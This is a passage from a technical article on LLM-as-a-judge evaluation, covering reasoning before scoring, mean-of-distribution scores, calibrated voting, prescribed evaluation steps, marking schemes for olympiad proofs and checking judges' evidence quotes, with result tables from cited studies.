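| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the judge's score was taken as the mean of its score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was taken as the most likely score. On this evidence, a developer who reads only the judge's text has little reason to drop the reasoning, and with GPT-4o would have lost a point by doing so. With the mean, GPT-4o was 0.6 points more accurate without reasoning on RewardBench and 0.4 points less accurate on MT-Bench. The large effects all come from the small models. Even on RewardBench's Reasoning subset, Llama-3.1-8B's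 accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.9% without reasoning.

Most of the mean's advantage over greedy scores in direct scoring comes from breaking ties. Greedy scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking the ties adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, for GPT-4o and 6.7 points for Llama, out of total gains of 4.0 and 7.1 points.

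When Wang and colleagues used a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the judges' most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama. They also tried a risk-averse version of the mean, which lowers an answer's score according to how far its distribution spreads below the mean. It added 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama on RewardBench, and almost nothing on MT-Bench.

### How much the spread narrowed

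Wang and colleagues attribute the small models' losses in pointwise scoring to sharpening, in which the judge commits to one line of reasoning and its initial uncertainty disappears. They measured sharpening by the average standard deviation of the judgment distribution, after rescaling every format to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge and format | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, direct |
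|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

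The spread was narrower with reasoning in every row. On the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's pointwise spread on RewardBench fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

But sharpening alone doesn't predict a loss of accuracy. GPT-4o's pointwise spread shrank more than Llama's, and its accuracy hardly moved.

The experiment also can't show that the information was permanently lost. The researchers followed one greedy chain and read the probabilities after it, so the figures with reasoning include the spread within that chain but not the spread between chains. The experiment therefore compares the whole distribution from direct scoring with only part of the distribution from scoring with reasoning. That is the right comparison for a developer who can make only one call per answer, but it doesn't show how well an average over ten chains would have done.

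### Small judges that have to name a winner

Pairwise ranking gave the opposite result for the three small models. These are the accuracies with the mean, in per cent:

| Judge | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
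| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers in one prompt requires a stronger model, so a small judge making that comparison gains more from writing out its reasoning than it loses from the narrower score distribution.

This explanation fits Llama and Mistral. It doesn't fully account for Prometheus's 33.4% on MT-Bench, because a judge that merely failed to compare the answers should score near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, particularly after averaging over both answer orders. Prometheus was trained to write feedback before its verdict, so it may perform badly when asked for a verdict alone.

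Asking the judge to score both answers instead of picking a winner largely removed the need for reasoning. Using the mean score and no written reasoning, Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench with pairwise scoring and 81.6% with pointwise scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring each answer itself acts as an intermediate step.

### How far the chain decides the answer

Evidence from a task other than judging supports the idea that a chain of thought determines the top answer. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven open reasoning models multiple-choice questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and they often disagreed. The researchers then had one model answer after reading a chain written by another.

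On one of the three datasets, the choice of chain accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy between these combinations, and the choice of answering model for almost none. The choice of chain accounted for 65% of the variation when the researchers kept only the first nine tenths of each chain, and 38% when they kept the first eight tenths. Chains usually end by stating a conclusion, which probably explains the sharp rise near the end.

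The probabilities of the remaining options followed a different pattern. The answering model accounted for 83% of the variation in how closely the distribution matched the human labels, and the chain for only 9%. In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, the model's distribution was closer to the human one after reasoning than before it. So a chain can determine the top answer without making the overall distribution worse. This doesn't contradict the results on small judges, because Chen, Hull and colleagues computed their probabilities differently from Wang's team and studied a different task. But it is a reason not to assume that reasoning always removes useful uncertainty.

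### Counting votes over several chains

In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) ignore token probabilities when the judge is a reasoning model. They report that once the judge has written its reasoning, one verdict has nearly all the probability, so weighting verdicts by probability adds little. Instead, they sample several chains of reasoning, half with the answers in each order, and count the votes for A, for B and for a tie.

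A majority vote treats a 5–4 split and a 9–0 sweep alike. Their method keeps the margin, with $c_A$ and $c_B$ standing for the votes each answer receives:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{c_A + 1}{c_B + 1}$$

The first quantity is 0.09 for a 5–4 vote split and 1.15 for a 9–0 split. The second is based on how many votes were ties. A small statistical model, fitted on pairs with known labels, converts these two quantities into probabilities for A, B and a tie, and the method picks the verdict with the lowest expected error. When B is better, calling A the winner counts as twice the error of calling a tie.

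With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, going from 4 chains to 12 raised the method's accuracy on factuality questions from 53.6% to 56.6%, while the majority vote's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. The correct label was a tie for 53.3% of these pairs, but the majority vote labeled only about 6% of them ties. On Chinese-to-English translations, it labeled about 49% of pairs ties, when 18% were. More votes can't correct a judge that calls ties too rarely or too often, because they only make the majority more likely to match the judge's most frequent verdict.

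Part of the method's advantage comes from the labelled pairs, which the majority vote doesn't use. With only 20 labelled pairs, the method beat the majority vote on the two tasks that the paper describes in detail, and the benefit levelled off at around 60 to 80 pairs. On the Chinese-to-English translations, Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with eight human raters, scoring each against the majority of the others. The judge beat four of the eight with 2 chains and seven with 12.

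These results help explain why Wang, Li and colleagues' 2023 judges improved when they averaged more reasoning-first samples. Averaging scores preserves the size of the margin, as the calibrated count does.

### Training a judge to use the mean

Standard training treats scores as unrelated words. If the correct score is 1, it penalises probability placed on a 5 no more than probability placed on a 2. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, train on the mean instead. Their judge writes one chain and then computes

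$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{5} y \, p(y \mid x, r), \qquad r \sim p(r \mid x)$$

Training penalises the squared distance between $\hat{y}$ and the correct score, and also teaches the model to write the chain. In the first of two stages, a model learns from chains that GPT-4 wrote. In the second, that model writes its own chains, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on them, paired with the correct scores. The second stage matters a lot because without it, the judge learns from GPT-4's chains but has to score after its own, which are different.

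For judges built on Mistral-7B, the average Pearson correlations over four test sets were:

| Training | Direct scoring | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, decoded score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Squared error, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Reasoning helped in both rows, although by less with the mean. Wang's team found the reverse for the untrained Mistral-7B in pointwise scoring. Evidently, a judge can still produce a useful spread of scores after a chain of reasoning if it has learned to use the chain. Even a model that Chiang and colleagues trained with the standard loss on self-written chains improved from 0.521 to 0.617 when they replaced its decoded score with the mean. GPT-4 generated the training scores and those of one test set, so the correlations partly measure how well a small judge imitates GPT-4.

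*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, further trains a Mistral-7B judge that has finished both stages, using reinforcement learning to reward chains that lead to a mean close to the correct score. This raised the judge's average correlation from 0.632, in the paper's own run of TRACT, to 0.679. Taking the mean after reasoning can add little when the judge hasn't been trained for it. For Qwen3-8B without further training, it moved the Pearson correlation from 0.436 to 0.437. For Prometheus-2-7B, Pearson rose from 0.591 to 0.607, but Kendall's tau fell from 0.493 to 0.478. The mean almost never produces a tie, so it probably lowers tau whenever the reference scores are tied.

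Averaging over more reasoning chains barely helped the trained judges REAL and TRACT. REAL's correlation rose from 0.679 with one chain to 0.681 with ten, and TRACT's stayed flat from one chain to five. A judge trained with the standard loss and evaluated on its decoded score did improve with more chains, but with five it still did worse than TRACT with one.

### When the API hides the probabilities

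Some commercial APIs return no token probabilities, and others return them only for the most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash through an interface that listed the top 20 tokens at each position, which is usually enough for a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers gave any score missing from the list a probability of 0.00001, which hardly affects the mean. On a scale of 0 to 100, a list of 20 tokens could leave out much of the distribution.

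The program also has to find the right token. A chain of thought contains stray digits, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts", and the probabilities at those positions have nothing to do with the score. In the same study, the program looks for a fixed label, "Score:", and takes the first valid digit after it. If the label is missing, the program looks for the word "score" or "rating" near a digit, and as a last resort takes the last valid digit in the reply. A manual check of 300 replies found no errors. The score is much easier to find if the prompt dictates the exact wording of the last line.

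For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability of every token that means yes and divides it by the total probability of the yes and no tokens. This score can rank answers that all receive a plain "yes".

If the API returns only text, the developer can estimate the same mean by averaging scores from repeated calls at temperature 1. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of calls. For answer A in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 0.50, so 20 samples give an error of about 0.11, which is small compared with the 0.9-point gap between A and B. With direct scoring, each extra sample requires one more reading of the prompt and a single output token. With reasoning, each sample requires a whole new chain, but the samples capture the spread between chains, which the token probabilities after one chain can't provide.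 At temperature 0, nearly every call returns the same score, so repeated calls add almost no information.

Developers who run an open-weight judge themselves can also estimate its uncertainty from its internal activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a simple linear model to do this for reasoning judges. The estimates were better calibrated than those from repeated sampling and took at most about a tenth of the computation.

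Sampling reduces only the error that varies from run to run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates this error from the effects of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method, which stay the same however many times the judge runs. If the judge overlooks the urgent line in nearly every chain, averaging the scores from a hundred chains won't correct the mistake.

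## Telling the judge how to reason

The reasoning-first prompt for the clinic summary left the method open, so the judge could check the dates and stop there. A more prescriptive prompt sets out the steps:

> List each statement in the summary. For each one, find what the notice says on the same matter and write whether the two agree. Then give a score from 1 to 5.

A judge that follows these steps is very unlikely to miss the urgent line. In the earlier example, 80% of the reasoning chains caught the contradiction, and the variance between chains was 1.44. If a fixed procedure raised that share to 98%, the variance would fall to 0.98 × 0.02 × 3², or about 0.18. Fixed steps may also keep a long chain within the rubric. But if the steps cover only dates and length, nearly every chain will miss the contradiction, and the judge will consistently give the wrong score.

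Most tests of prescribed reasoning come from competition mathematics, where a grader has to follow a long argument and decide how many points to deduct for each flaw. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) compares prompts on two sets of human-graded solutions. Letting the judge reason freely often made its scores less consistent and had no significant effect on performance. Giving the judge a deliberate structure for its reasoning often improved agreement with the human grades, compared with scoring without reasoning. The pattern was strongest in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Since those models reason at length anyway, the benefit probably comes more from the content of the steps than from the extra text.

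A general instruction to work step by step can still leave a judge's grades far from human grades. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each proof step by step, find all its errors and then grade it from 0 to 7. On model-written proofs for two 2025 olympiads, its grades had a correlation of 0.665 with the human grades but were off by 2.3 points on average. Giving every proof the average human grade would have reduced that error to about 1.9 points. The judge was mostly too generous to weak and half-finished proofs, although it separated sound proofs from unsound ones fairly well.

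### Steps generated from the rubric

G-Eval, the judging method that takes a probability-weighted mean of the scores, also automates the writing of steps. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, give a model the task description and the criterion, followed by the words "Evaluation steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. That list then goes into the judge's prompt. For the clinic summary, the result might look like this:

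> Rate how faithful the summary is to the source, from 1 to 5. [Rubric]
>
> Evaluation steps: 1. Read the source and note its main facts. 2. Check the summary against them. 3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.
>
> Source: [text]. Summary: [text]. Faithfulness (score only):

The method's name for this, automatic chain of thought, is misleading. The model writes the steps without seeing the summary to be judged, and the judge then replies with only a number, so neither writes any reasoning about that summary.

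Chiang and Lee tested GPT-3.5 with and without the generated steps, asking only for a score each time. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval:

| Criterion | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.450 |
| Factual consistency | 0.328 | 0.370 |
| Fluency | 0.361 | 0.319 |
| Relevance | 0.353 | 0.403 |

All four differences are statistically significant. But the loss on fluency depends on the measure, because Kendall's tau rose from 0.177 to 0.203. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to three criteria and lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311.

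Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the generated steps often just paraphrased the criterion and instructions already in the prompt. They also point out that in the original G-Eval results with GPT-4, the correlations with and without steps often differed by less than 0.02. Asking GPT-3.5 for an analysis before the score, without generated steps, worked better than giving it the steps on all four SummEval criteria.

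G-Eval's prompt was also more sensitive to changes. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, its correlations fell considerably, while the correlations for prompts that asked for an explanation hardly changed. This may be partly because averaging 20 scores given without explanations helps less at a low temperature. Adding a sentence that cast the model as a human annotator also hurt G-Eval's prompt but not the others.

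Generating the steps takes very little compute, since one list serves every text judged on that criterion. A developer should still read the list before using it, because there is little reason to expect a gain if it only restates the rubric.

### Solving the problem first

When a question has a right answer, the judge can work it out before grading:

> Solve the problem yourself, step by step. Then compare each answer with your solution and name the better one.

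Zheng and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without this instruction. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. The two answers being judged were $115 and $295. GPT-4 declared the second correct, then wrote out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. It got $280 when given the question alone. The default prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict, but this didn't prevent the mistake because GPT-4 began the explanation with its conclusion.

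They then compared three prompts on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default: compare the answers, explain, then decide | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, in the same reply | 6 of 20 |
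| Solve it in a separate call, then use that solution as the reference | 3 of 20 |

Both of the lower rows rely on GPT-4's own solution. In the middle row, GPT-4 worked on the problem with the two answers in the prompt, and it often made exactly the same mistake as one of them. Solving the problem in a separate call keeps the answers out of the prompt. This adds little compute, because one solution can be reused for every answer to the same question. Still, with only ten questions, the difference between six failures and three could easily be chance.

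The failure count also leaves out correct answers that the judge rejects. A judge that solves a problem wrongly will tend to reject correct answers to it, even if it solves the problem in a separate call. If a judge gets 90% of problems right and always grades against its own solution, it will reject correct answers to the other 10%. Before using this prompt, a developer should measure how often the judge can solve the problems it will grade.

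### Comparing with a reference answer

A trusted reference answer removes the need for the judge to solve anything:

> Reference answer: [text]. Compare the answer with the reference point by point. The reference is one correct solution. If the answer takes a different route, check that route on its own merits. Then give a score.

Current models judge answers almost perfectly when the answer is a single number or formula. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, switched from a rule-based parser to an LLM judge in August 2026. On the platform's earlier research questions, the new judge matched the known label for 99.65% of responses.

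Whole solutions are harder, but comparison does well there too. It was the most reliable method in *Rethinking LLM Judges*, where its correlation with human grades ranked in the top three on all five judge models and first on three of them. It took a single call and did better than G-Eval and two more elaborate methods, Chain-of-Verification (the model generates questions to check its own draft) and Debate (several model calls generate arguments about the grade).

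*Mixture of Graders* (2026) tests 13 grading methods. Comparison with a reference is again the best single method on average, but in hindsight some other method did best on 76% of problems. That figure is weak evidence for varying the method, because if 13 equally good methods differed only by luck, any one of them would fail to come first on 92% of problems (12 in 13). Better evidence comes from a small model trained to pick a method for each problem, given only the problem and the reference. It beat the best fixed method with every open-weight judge, cutting the squared error by up to 27.8%.

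A judge given a reference answer may penalise a valid answer for differing from it. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) uses a grading prompt that includes two reminders that a student's solution need not match the sample. Mahdavi and colleagues collect many correct solutions to each problem from an online forum. Their judge sorts these into groups by method and grades each proof against the most similar group. A developer can check for the problem by keeping the question fixed and varying the method of solution, as *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) does with worked solutions to equations. If correct answers by different methods get different scores, the judge is grading how closely they resemble the reference.

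### Planning the evaluation

G-Eval writes its steps once per criterion. EvalPlanner, the method of *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), uses a written evaluation plan and then has the judge carry it out. The execution prompt contains the question, both answers and the plan. It tells the judge to follow the plan step by step, stick to it and finish with a verdict. A simple version uses two calls:

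> Call 1: Write a plan for judging answers to the question below. State what a good answer must contain and how to check it. Do not judge anything yet.
>
> Call 2: Follow the plan step by step for both answers and explain what you find. Use no other criteria. Then name the better answer.

In this version, the model writes the plan before it sees the answers, so neither answer can influence the criteria. For the clinic notice, a good plan would be to check the closing dates and whether the urgent line stays open, rather than just to "check the summary against the source". But the model must stick to the plan, so it may not penalize a serious fault that the plan doesn't cover.

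EvalPlanner also trains the judge over several rounds, with each version of the model producing the next round's training examples. The trained judge's performance therefore doesn't show how much a plan in the prompt would help an untrained judge.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of prompted judges, found little use for extra structure. It tested five approaches on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to make models produce harmful content. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt worked best. Its average error, as a percentage of the scale, was 9 to 25 points lower than that of the baseline judges. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria did consistently worse. Having a model refine the rubric or optimising the prompt automatically often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to synthetic test cases. The one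 partial exception was grading against a list of items, which may help small models or tasks with many separate requirements.

These methods mostly rearranged or reworded criteria the judge already had. G-Eval's paraphrased steps have the same weakness. Olympiad grading is a better test of planning because its plans contain facts about the specific problem.

### Marking schemes for olympiad proofs

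In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025), experts graded 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme that listed the steps a proof should reach, the points for each step and the deductions for particular gaps. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Six judges then graded the proofs with the marking scheme, a reference solution, both or neither. The table gives the average difference, in points, between the judges' grades and the experts' grades.

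| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference did, partly because the experts had graded with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its accuracy fell.

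Adding the reference to the marking scheme reduced the error only for o3. It also raised the average grade from all six judges by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If judges were deducting points from proofs for departing from the reference, the grades should have gone down.

Ma and colleagues kept both documents in the prompt and varied how closely three of the judges had to follow the scheme. A flexible instruction allowed credit for valid alternative routes, and a strict one penalised any departure. The strict instruction lowered the average error from 1.37 to 1.27 for o4-mini and from 1.34 to 1.23 for Gemini, but raised it from 0.96 to 1.10 for o3. They conclude that weaker judges need firmer guidance.

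Another possible explanation is that the strict instruction simply offset some of the judges' generosity, which a developer could also do by subtracting a constant from the scores. With the flexible instruction, o4-mini and Gemini scored proofs too high by 0.76 and 0.63 points on average, while o3 was almost exactly right. The strict instruction lowered all three judges' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and it made each judge worse at ranking the proofs of a given problem, as measured by Kendall's tau.

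Splitting the job into two calls had a similar effect. The judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed the key errors in it, then used that list to assign a grade. The average error fell by 0.12 points for o4-mini and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1, but rose by 0.10 for o3. Having the judge criticise its first grade and then issue a final one made little difference for either model tested.

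A judge that finds an error may still deduct the wrong number of points for it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses real students' solutions, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key mistake but gave too many points. The experts had held the student to the milestones in the rubric. A prompt for this kind of grading should therefore ask the judge to state, for each milestone, whether the solution reaches it and how many points to award, before adding up the total.

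### Newer judges and smaller judges

Newer models still fall short of experts at grading proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 48 flawed, human-graded proofs, which they made by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. When given a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model had a weighted kappa below 0.70, while the kappa between two experts was 0.76. Without either, the best model reached 0.53, since it had to find a solution as well as grade one.

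The two documents raised weighted kappa by 0.06 on average, but some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues read the replies and found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead, so a judge needs enough skill to use the documents. Because every flawed proof started out as a copy of the reference, this test can't show whether a judge would unfairly penalize a proof that uses a different valid method.

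Ospanov and colleagues also propose a judge that writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, concentrating on the most promising grades. The table compares this judge's weighted kappa with that of a majority vote over 16 runs of Ma and colleagues' prompt.

| Judge | Majority vote | Justify every grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
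| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The gains may come from making the judge consider low grades even when its first impression is favourable. The majority vote's grades were 1.3 to 2.2 points too high on average with the three models that improved, and slightly too low with DeepSeek. With only 48 proofs, the gain for Kimi could be noise.

Cheap judges may be enough for a plain pass or fail. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof and a grading rubric for each of 200 cases. Three inexpensive open-weight models agreed with the human decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at up to a hundredth of the cost, though a sample of 200 is too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points. Small models did poorly in the other study,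 but the two results are compatible because deciding whether a proof is sound is easier than deciding whether a broken one deserves two points or four.

### Working out the steps from human ratings

Marking schemes suit problems with known solutions. A quality such as the complexity of a short story has no reference answer, and the raters' instructions are often vague. The human ratings contain some information about what the raters were looking for, which *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover.

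A reasoning model rates each story several times, writing out its reasoning, and the researchers keep a reasoning chain only if its rating matches the human one. They take ten of these chains for each score level and have a model summarise the common patterns as step-by-step instructions. To improve the rubric, they extract short criticisms from 50 chains per level, group similar ones and have a model write new score descriptions from the most typical examples.

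The original rubric for complexity described a 3 as a story with some complexity that "lacks depth in certain areas". Under the new instructions, the judge identifies the characters, plot, themes and setting, then checks whether these are developed and connected. The instructions also add a rule for a borderline case that the original rubric didn't cover. A story that attempts several layers of ideas should count as more complex even if the attempt doesn't fully succeed.

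Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that the refined instructions and rubric significantly improved agreement between LLM judges and humans, and also among judges from different companies. The main result measures the combined effect of the new steps and the new score descriptions.

A matching score doesn't prove that the model reasoned as the human did. On a five-point scale, a model guessing at random has about an 89% chance of matching the human rating at least once in ten tries, and the method would keep that chain. Summarising many chains should reduce the influence of lucky matches, but it can't remove a pattern that most of the chains share. The refined instructions therefore need testing on human ratings that weren't used to write them, which is how the researchers evaluated theirs.

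## Requiring quotes and checking them

A judge can follow every prescribed step and still misreport the clinic notice. It might write that the urgent line closes over Christmas, which is false, and then give the summary a 5. A person would have to reread the notice to catch the mistake. A simple program couldn't catch it, because a free explanation contains nothing the program can look up in the notice.

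Evidence can be checked when it points to a specific place. An evidence quote copies a passage exactly, so a program can search for it. A sentence number takes fewer tokens, but the program can confirm only that the sentence exists. Judges of machine translation mark error spans, the exact words in the translation that are wrong. When the output comes from an AI agent, which acts by calling tools such as a calendar, the judge can give the identifier of a tool call and quote from its input or result.

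### Checking quotes from the clinic notice

First, a program numbers the sentences of the notice. The prompt then asks for a number and a quote:

> Notice. N1: The clinic is closed from 24 to 26 December. N2: The urgent line stays open.
>
> Summary: The clinic and its urgent line are closed from 24 to 26 December.
>
> List each claim in the summary. For each one, give the number of the notice sentence that bears on it, copy the relevant words exactly, and write whether they support or contradict the claim. Do not give a score yet.

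A good reply would contain this:

| Claim | Sentence | Quote | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic is closed from 24 to 26 December | N1 | "closed from 24 to 26 December" | supports |
| The urgent line is closed | N2 | "The urgent line stays open" | contradicts |

The program looks up N2 and checks whether the quoted words occur in it, which takes one line of code. If any quote fails, the program rejects the reply and runs the judge again. At temperature 0 the judge will mostly repeat the same misquote, so it helps to turn sampling on or to name the quote that failed. After two or three failures, the case should go to a person. Once every quote passes, the program makes a second call to the judge, sending both texts and the checked quotes and requesting the score.

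Asking for the score at the end of the first reply is cheaper. But if the program then finds a bad quote, it has to discard the score too, because the judge has already based the score on that quote.

An exact-match rule can reject acceptable quotes. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and back each claim with an exact quote. The models were writing answers rather than judging them, but the copying task is the same. Besides exact matches, the researchers accepted quotes that differed only in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, and quotes with an ellipsis in the middle. Under these rules, 11 of the 14 models copied at least 94% of their quotes correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 69.0% correctly, but only 44.8% of its quotes matched character for character, so exact matching would have rejected about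 a third of its acceptable quotes.

Quotes with ellipses need care because they can join text from different sentences into a false statement. "The clinic … stays open" joins the start of N1 to the end of N2, and is false even though both pieces occur in the notice in that order. Requiring both pieces to come from the same numbered sentence prevents this kind of error.

### What a matching quote proves

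A match proves that the passage exists where the judge placed it, but not that the passage justifies the score or even influenced it. Suppose the judge quotes "closed from 24 to 26 December" from N1 and gives the summary a 5. The quote is real and relevant, so the check passes without revealing the contradiction in N2.

In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verified quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the rest had partial support. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and its quote supported recommending aspirin but didn't mention the starting week. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections that Claude had already read, it found enough of the missing evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%. So most of the claims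 were sound, and the main problem was that Claude had quoted too little.

A developer can use a separate call to check whether quotes support a claim. In that study, a judge saw only the question, one claim and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none. On 70 cases, its kappa with two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper, was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the 0.85 between the humans. A simpler remedy is to change the original request. Telling the models that their quotes must support every point of a claim improved support for most models and hardly affected how accurately they copied the quotes.

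Judges can also point to the right passage for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models notice that an answer relies on a clause that is no longer in force. When the models saw both versions of the clause and any complaint counted, Qwen2.5-14B caught 62% of the faults and a Gemma model caught 76%. When the complaint also had to say that the clause had been replaced, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. Nearly all the complaints had named the correct clause.

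Both judges also flagged many correct answers, so even the looser figures make them look better than they are. The stricter figures are approximate, because the program that decided whether a reason was right agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies. Still, a string check would have passed nearly all of these complaints. The equivalent in the clinic case is a judge that quotes "The urgent line stays open" and then complains that the summary left out the phone number.

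Long quotes can also get a judge credit for errors it hasn't noticed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares two ways of counting the errors a judge has found. One gives credit whenever the judge's quotes overlap a marked error. The other has a small language model decide whether the judge's complaint identifies the error. Judges with the source document were credited with 92% of errors by the overlap method and 91% by the language model. Judges without it were credited with 95% by the overlap method but 65% by the language model, because they quoted so much text that they covered nearly every error, whether or not they had noticed it. Limiting the length of quotes makes it harder to get credit this way, and so does requiring one specific complaint per quote.

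### Criteria with nothing to quote

If the summary had read only "The clinic is closed from 24 to 26 December", its fault would be an omission, which no quote from the summary could show. The judge could instead quote N2 from the notice and state that the summary has nothing to match it. The program could confirm that the quote appears in the notice, but not that the summary omits the information.

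The developer can also reverse the task by having the judge go through the notice sentence by sentence, quoting the matching words from the summary or writing "none". A program can't verify that "none" is correct, but it can check that the judge answered for every sentence. This reduces the risk that the judge skips something, but it makes the reply much longer when the source is long.

The prompt in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), a paper on translation, handles omissions with an empty span and an explanation, which in its example names the missing phrase, "the account holder". The checking program needs a separate rule for empty spans, because in most programming languages an empty string counts as part of every text. Otherwise, a judge could leave every quote blank and pass.

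A reference answer can show the judge what a response should include. In Wei and colleagues' prompt for questions about cancer research, the judge uses the reference to identify omissions, but not as evidence that a statement is true. A response that omits a major required component can't get the top score. The prompt also states that "a valid identifier alone does not prove support", so a correct citation number gets no credit by itself.

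Some criteria can't be settled from the text. For these, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the judge a third verdict, "cannot assess", beside "met" and "unmet". The developer chooses how to count it. If an answer meets two of three equally weighted criteria and the judge can't assess the third, skipping the third gives a perfect score, while counting it as zero gives 0.67. Skipping is risky if an answer can score higher by being vague.

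Quotes can only partly support a score on criteria that depend on the whole text, such as flow or creativity. A judge can quote a clumsy transition, but one transition doesn't prove that an essay lacks coherence. Requiring a quote for such criteria may push the judge towards small faults because they are easy to cite.

### Checklists without quotes

Many judges split the rubric into small questions, which gives part of the benefit of checkable evidence. CheckEval, a method from 2025, turns each criterion into checklist questions that the judge answers from a fixed set of responses. For the clinic summary, the questions might be "Are the dates correct?" and "Does the summary give the right status for the urgent line?" The score follows from the answers, so a developer can see which one lowered it, but no program checks the answers against the text.

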